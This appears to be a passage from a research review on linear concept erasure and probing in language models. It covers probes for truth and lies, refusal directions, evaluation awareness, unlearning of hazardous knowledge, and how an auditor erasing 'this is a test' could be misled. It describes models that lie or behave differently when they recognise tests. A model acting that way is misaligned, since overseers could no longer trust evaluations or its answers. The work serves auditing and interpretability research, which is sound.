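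Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, object that ordinary angles between probes are misleading here. The representations they studied had 8,192 dimensions but varied appreciably in fewer than 100, so noise in the others can make two similar probes look unrelated. When they weighted the dimensions by how much the data vary along them, the similarity between two probes explained 98% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

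In Llama-3.3-70B, probes for five kinds of truth, including logical and fictional truth, worked well on one another's data but were close to chance on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, so general and specific directions seem to coexist.

Ying and colleagues then used LEACE to erase one kind of truth at a time. Linear probes for the erased kind fell to chance accuracy, while new probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data. An auditor who uses labels from trivia questions to erase "true or false" may therefore leave other kinds of truth intact. The researchers say they tested only linear structure and that nonlinear representations of truth may exist.

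*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives one reason to expect a linear truth direction. Its one-layer model is trained on pairs of consecutive facts that are either both true or both random. How confidently the model should predict the second fact therefore depends on whether the first is true, and the model learns a direction that encodes the first fact's truth.

Detecting deception is harder because there are different kinds of lies. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on lies from other settings. In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.47 and quadratic probes 0.42. Both were far below 0.5 when a model falsely denied having hazardous knowledge, which suggests the direction they learned pointed the wrong way. Linear probes trained on each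 setting's own lies averaged 0.93, although these probes read the representation after a follow-up question. In Gemma-2-27B, quadratic probes did slightly better than linear ones, averaging 0.54 against 0.49.

Moustafa and colleagues also tried INLP and inferred that it only partially removes the deception signal. The evidence for this is weak, because most of the probes failed to transfer to the test settings even without INLP.

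### Refusal

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) finds several directions that affect refusal independently and describes the geometry of refusal in terms of cones. A cone here is a set of directions that contains every positive combination of its members, so it can fill part of a subspace with more than one dimension.

Finlayson and colleagues studied a single refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct and found two basins along it, regions towards which later layers pull nearby vectors. Representations of refusals fell into one basin and those of compliant answers into the other, so refusal along this direction is closer to binary than graded.

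Together, these results suggest a subspace with distinct regions, and neither is evidence of a closed curve. As with truth, a linear probe that falls to chance accuracy after erasure doesn't show that refusal depends on a single mechanism.

### Awareness of evaluation

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use, which would make the test misleading. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this recognition in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. At each layer, they averaged the differences between the paired prompts' representations to get a single direction.

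At the best layer of every model, the direction separated real user conversations from prompts in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7, and random directions did worse. But the benchmark prompts also differ from ordinary conversations in topic and style, which may account for some of the separation. An AUROC of 0.7 is also well short of perfect, so other parts of the representation may hold information that the direction misses.

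Position along the direction poorly predicted whether a model's answer showed signs of recognising the test. Another language model scored the answers for such signs and gave at least 93.9% of each model's answers a zero. The rank correlation between this score and position along the direction never exceeded 0.19, about the same as for random directions. Yet in all four models where the researchers tried it, pushing representations along the direction increased mentions of evaluation, so the direction can still influence what models write.

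Heidari and colleagues did not erase the direction or look for curved representations. An earlier study, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), also built on the linear representation hypothesis. Neither study rules out a representation with more dimensions, such as one that distinguishes several kinds of test.

### Hazardous knowledge

Hazardous knowledge fits the definition of a concept label poorly. The label Z has one value per input, such as "this text is about virology", while knowledge of virology consists of many facts stored in the weights. An eraser could remove information about a text's topic without changing those facts.

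Researchers who try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model usually change its weights, then test its answers. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) and *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) both use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Accuracy near chance means that the model picks the right option about as often as it would by guessing, but the information may still be in its representations.

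There are good reasons to doubt that unlearning removes knowledge from a model. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) finds that some neurons come to suppress the knowledge during unlearning while the knowledge stays in place. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) and *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) both cite evidence that later training can bring the knowledge back. The latter describes an alternative method that confines the knowledge to designated parameters and then removes all of them.

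### Where linear erasure is enough

Linear erasure is a good choice when the only user of the representation is linear. Suppose a search engine ranks documents by the dot product of each document's vector with a query. This score is a weighted sum of the document's coordinates. If LEACE makes the average German document equal to the average French one, then the two languages receive the same average score for every possible query. (One language can still have more documents at the very top, if its scores are more spread out.)

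*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) shows the benefit of linear erasure on real document vectors, including those of German and French summaries of Swiss court cases. The summaries formed two clusters by language before erasure, and the clusters overlapped after LEACE. Erasing information about the documents' language or source never reduced performance on the paper's tasks. LEACE helped most when the unwanted concept lay along one of the main directions in which the vectors varied.

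LEACE is also cheap and exact on its fitting data, and it has no training run that might get stuck.

A large effect on behaviour can be informative even if the erasure is incomplete. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) tested whether language models that accept speech rely on an internal transcript. In the model Ultravox, erasing text information reduced accuracy to between 0 and 0.3% on every task. Erasing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by only 4.0 points on one text task and 1.5 on another. Any text information that remained after erasure was evidently not enough for the model to perform the tasks.

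### Adversaries who choose last

One argument against relying on linear erasure is that the adversary picks a predictor after the engineer has fitted the eraser and released the edited vectors. Linear guardedness covers only linear predictors, but the adversary can inspect the edited vectors and then choose a predictor from any family. The engineer therefore has to block every predictor, since the adversary needs only one that works.

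Testing erasure with only one kind of nonlinear probe can miss information that another kind would recover. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* tested its erased vectors with neural networks, a kernel classifier and a nearest-neighbour method. On biographies, nearest neighbours recovered the most about gender, with 56.8% accuracy against a baseline of 53.7%, and the kernel classifier recovered the least, with 54.3%. On tweets labelled for sentiment, a neural network recovered the most about dialect and nearest neighbours the least.

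Training can have the same effect as an adversary if the network keeps learning while the eraser is in place, as in Fel and colleagues' experiment on bird photographs.

The weight this argument deserves depends on who will see the vectors. A company that uses LEACE inside its own linear classifier controls which predictor receives the vectors, but it loses that control if it publishes them.

### An auditor erases "this is a test"

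Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model behaves well only because it recognises tests. They use the before-and-after comparison from amnesic probing, which *LIBERTy* (2026) also uses to estimate a concept's effect. They label prompts as "test" or "not a test", apply LEACE at one layer, and confirm that a linear probe's accuracy has fallen to chance. The model gives the same answers on a safety benchmark as it did before the erasure.

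The auditor would like to conclude that the model doesn't rely on recognising tests. Several other explanations fit the result equally well.

| Explanation | A check that would help |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't use the concept | Ruling out the other explanations |
| Later layers use a nonlinear remnant | Nonlinear probes on the edited vectors and in later layers |
| Other tokens or layers supply the concept | Erasure at all tokens and several layers, then new probes |
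| The label captured something else, such as the style of benchmark prompts | Pairs of prompts with the same topic and style |
| The eraser doesn't work on the benchmark's prompts | A probe tested on that benchmark |
| The model had already used the concept before the edited layer | Erasure at earlier layers |
| General damage cancelled the effect | Erasure of random directions |
| The model treats every edited prompt as a test | Prompts from ordinary use, and steering in both directions |
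| The benchmark can't detect the difference | More prompts, and a case where behaviour is known to change |

Erasing the distinction between tests and ordinary use can make a model treat every prompt as a test, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the model stores this concept as a score of +1 for tests and −1 for ordinary use, and behaves carefully whenever the score is above −0.5. If half of the prompts used to fit LEACE are tests, the eraser gives every prompt a score of 0, so the model is careful everywhere. Its behaviour depends entirely on the concept, but its answers on the benchmark don't change, and the effect of erasure would appear only on prompts from ordinary use.

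If only one in ten fitting prompts were a test, the average score would instead be −0.8, and the eraser would make every prompt look like ordinary use. The model would then perform carelessly on the benchmark, and the auditor would discover the problem. The same eraser with the same label can therefore give opposite results, depending on the mix of prompts used to fit it.

Sample size also limits what the auditor can conclude. If none of 200 answers changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 1.5% at the 95% confidence level, which might matter for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

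Steering can help show whether the benchmark is sensitive enough. If pushing the representation towards "not a test" changes the answers, the benchmark can at least detect an effect of that direction. Cho and colleagues used steering this way with a learned correctness direction. Moving along it changed one model's error rate by 9.1 percentage points across the full range they tried, compared with less than one point for random directions.

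### What a sound report should state

A report should give the label's possible values, how the researchers assigned them and how common each value was in the fitting data, because the label coding can change the result. In the speech model Qwen2-Audio, erasing one coding of the text reduced accuracy to zero on four of five tasks. After erasure with another coding, *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* still measured 20.1% accuracy on one of those tasks and 35.5% on another.

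Researchers who report an erasure result should state the layers and token positions where they applied the eraser and the probes, and whether they fitted the eraser to single tokens or to averages over many. Even punctuation can affect the result. Vicidomini read the representation at a full stop after each statement. Without the full stop, the last token was the answer itself, and the average gap between a full linear probe and a single direction shrank from 0.094 to 0.016. Truth then looked almost one-dimensional because the probe was partly detecting which word came last.

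Readers need to know which kinds of probe the researchers trained as adversaries, how much tuning and data each had, and whether any also received a related label, such as the task. Researchers should report the highest leakage measured with any probe.

Fitting the eraser, training the probes and testing them each need separate examples. In each of five rounds, *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* used 120 examples to fit the eraser, 40 to train the probe and 40 to test it, with examples based on the same question kept in the same split. To support a claim about new settings, the test should also include prompts from a source not used to fit the eraser.

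A report on concept erasure should state what information was meant to survive and how much of it did (the control accuracy). When Avitan and colleagues erased the concept of safety, they used the helpfulness of responses as the control, and they caution that this measurement covers only the controls they chose. A claim about behaviour also needs comparisons with arbitrary edits. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) compares each erasure with the removal of a random subspace and with erasers fitted to shuffled labels.

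An adequate summary for the auditor, invented here as an example, might read: "We fitted LEACE to the last token at layer 20, using 8,000 prompts, half of them tests. On prompts from two unseen benchmarks and from ordinary use, linear probes performed at chance, and the best of three nonlinear probes scored 6 points above the baseline. Topic accuracy fell by less than a point. Behaviour did not change, but we did not edit other tokens or probe later layers."
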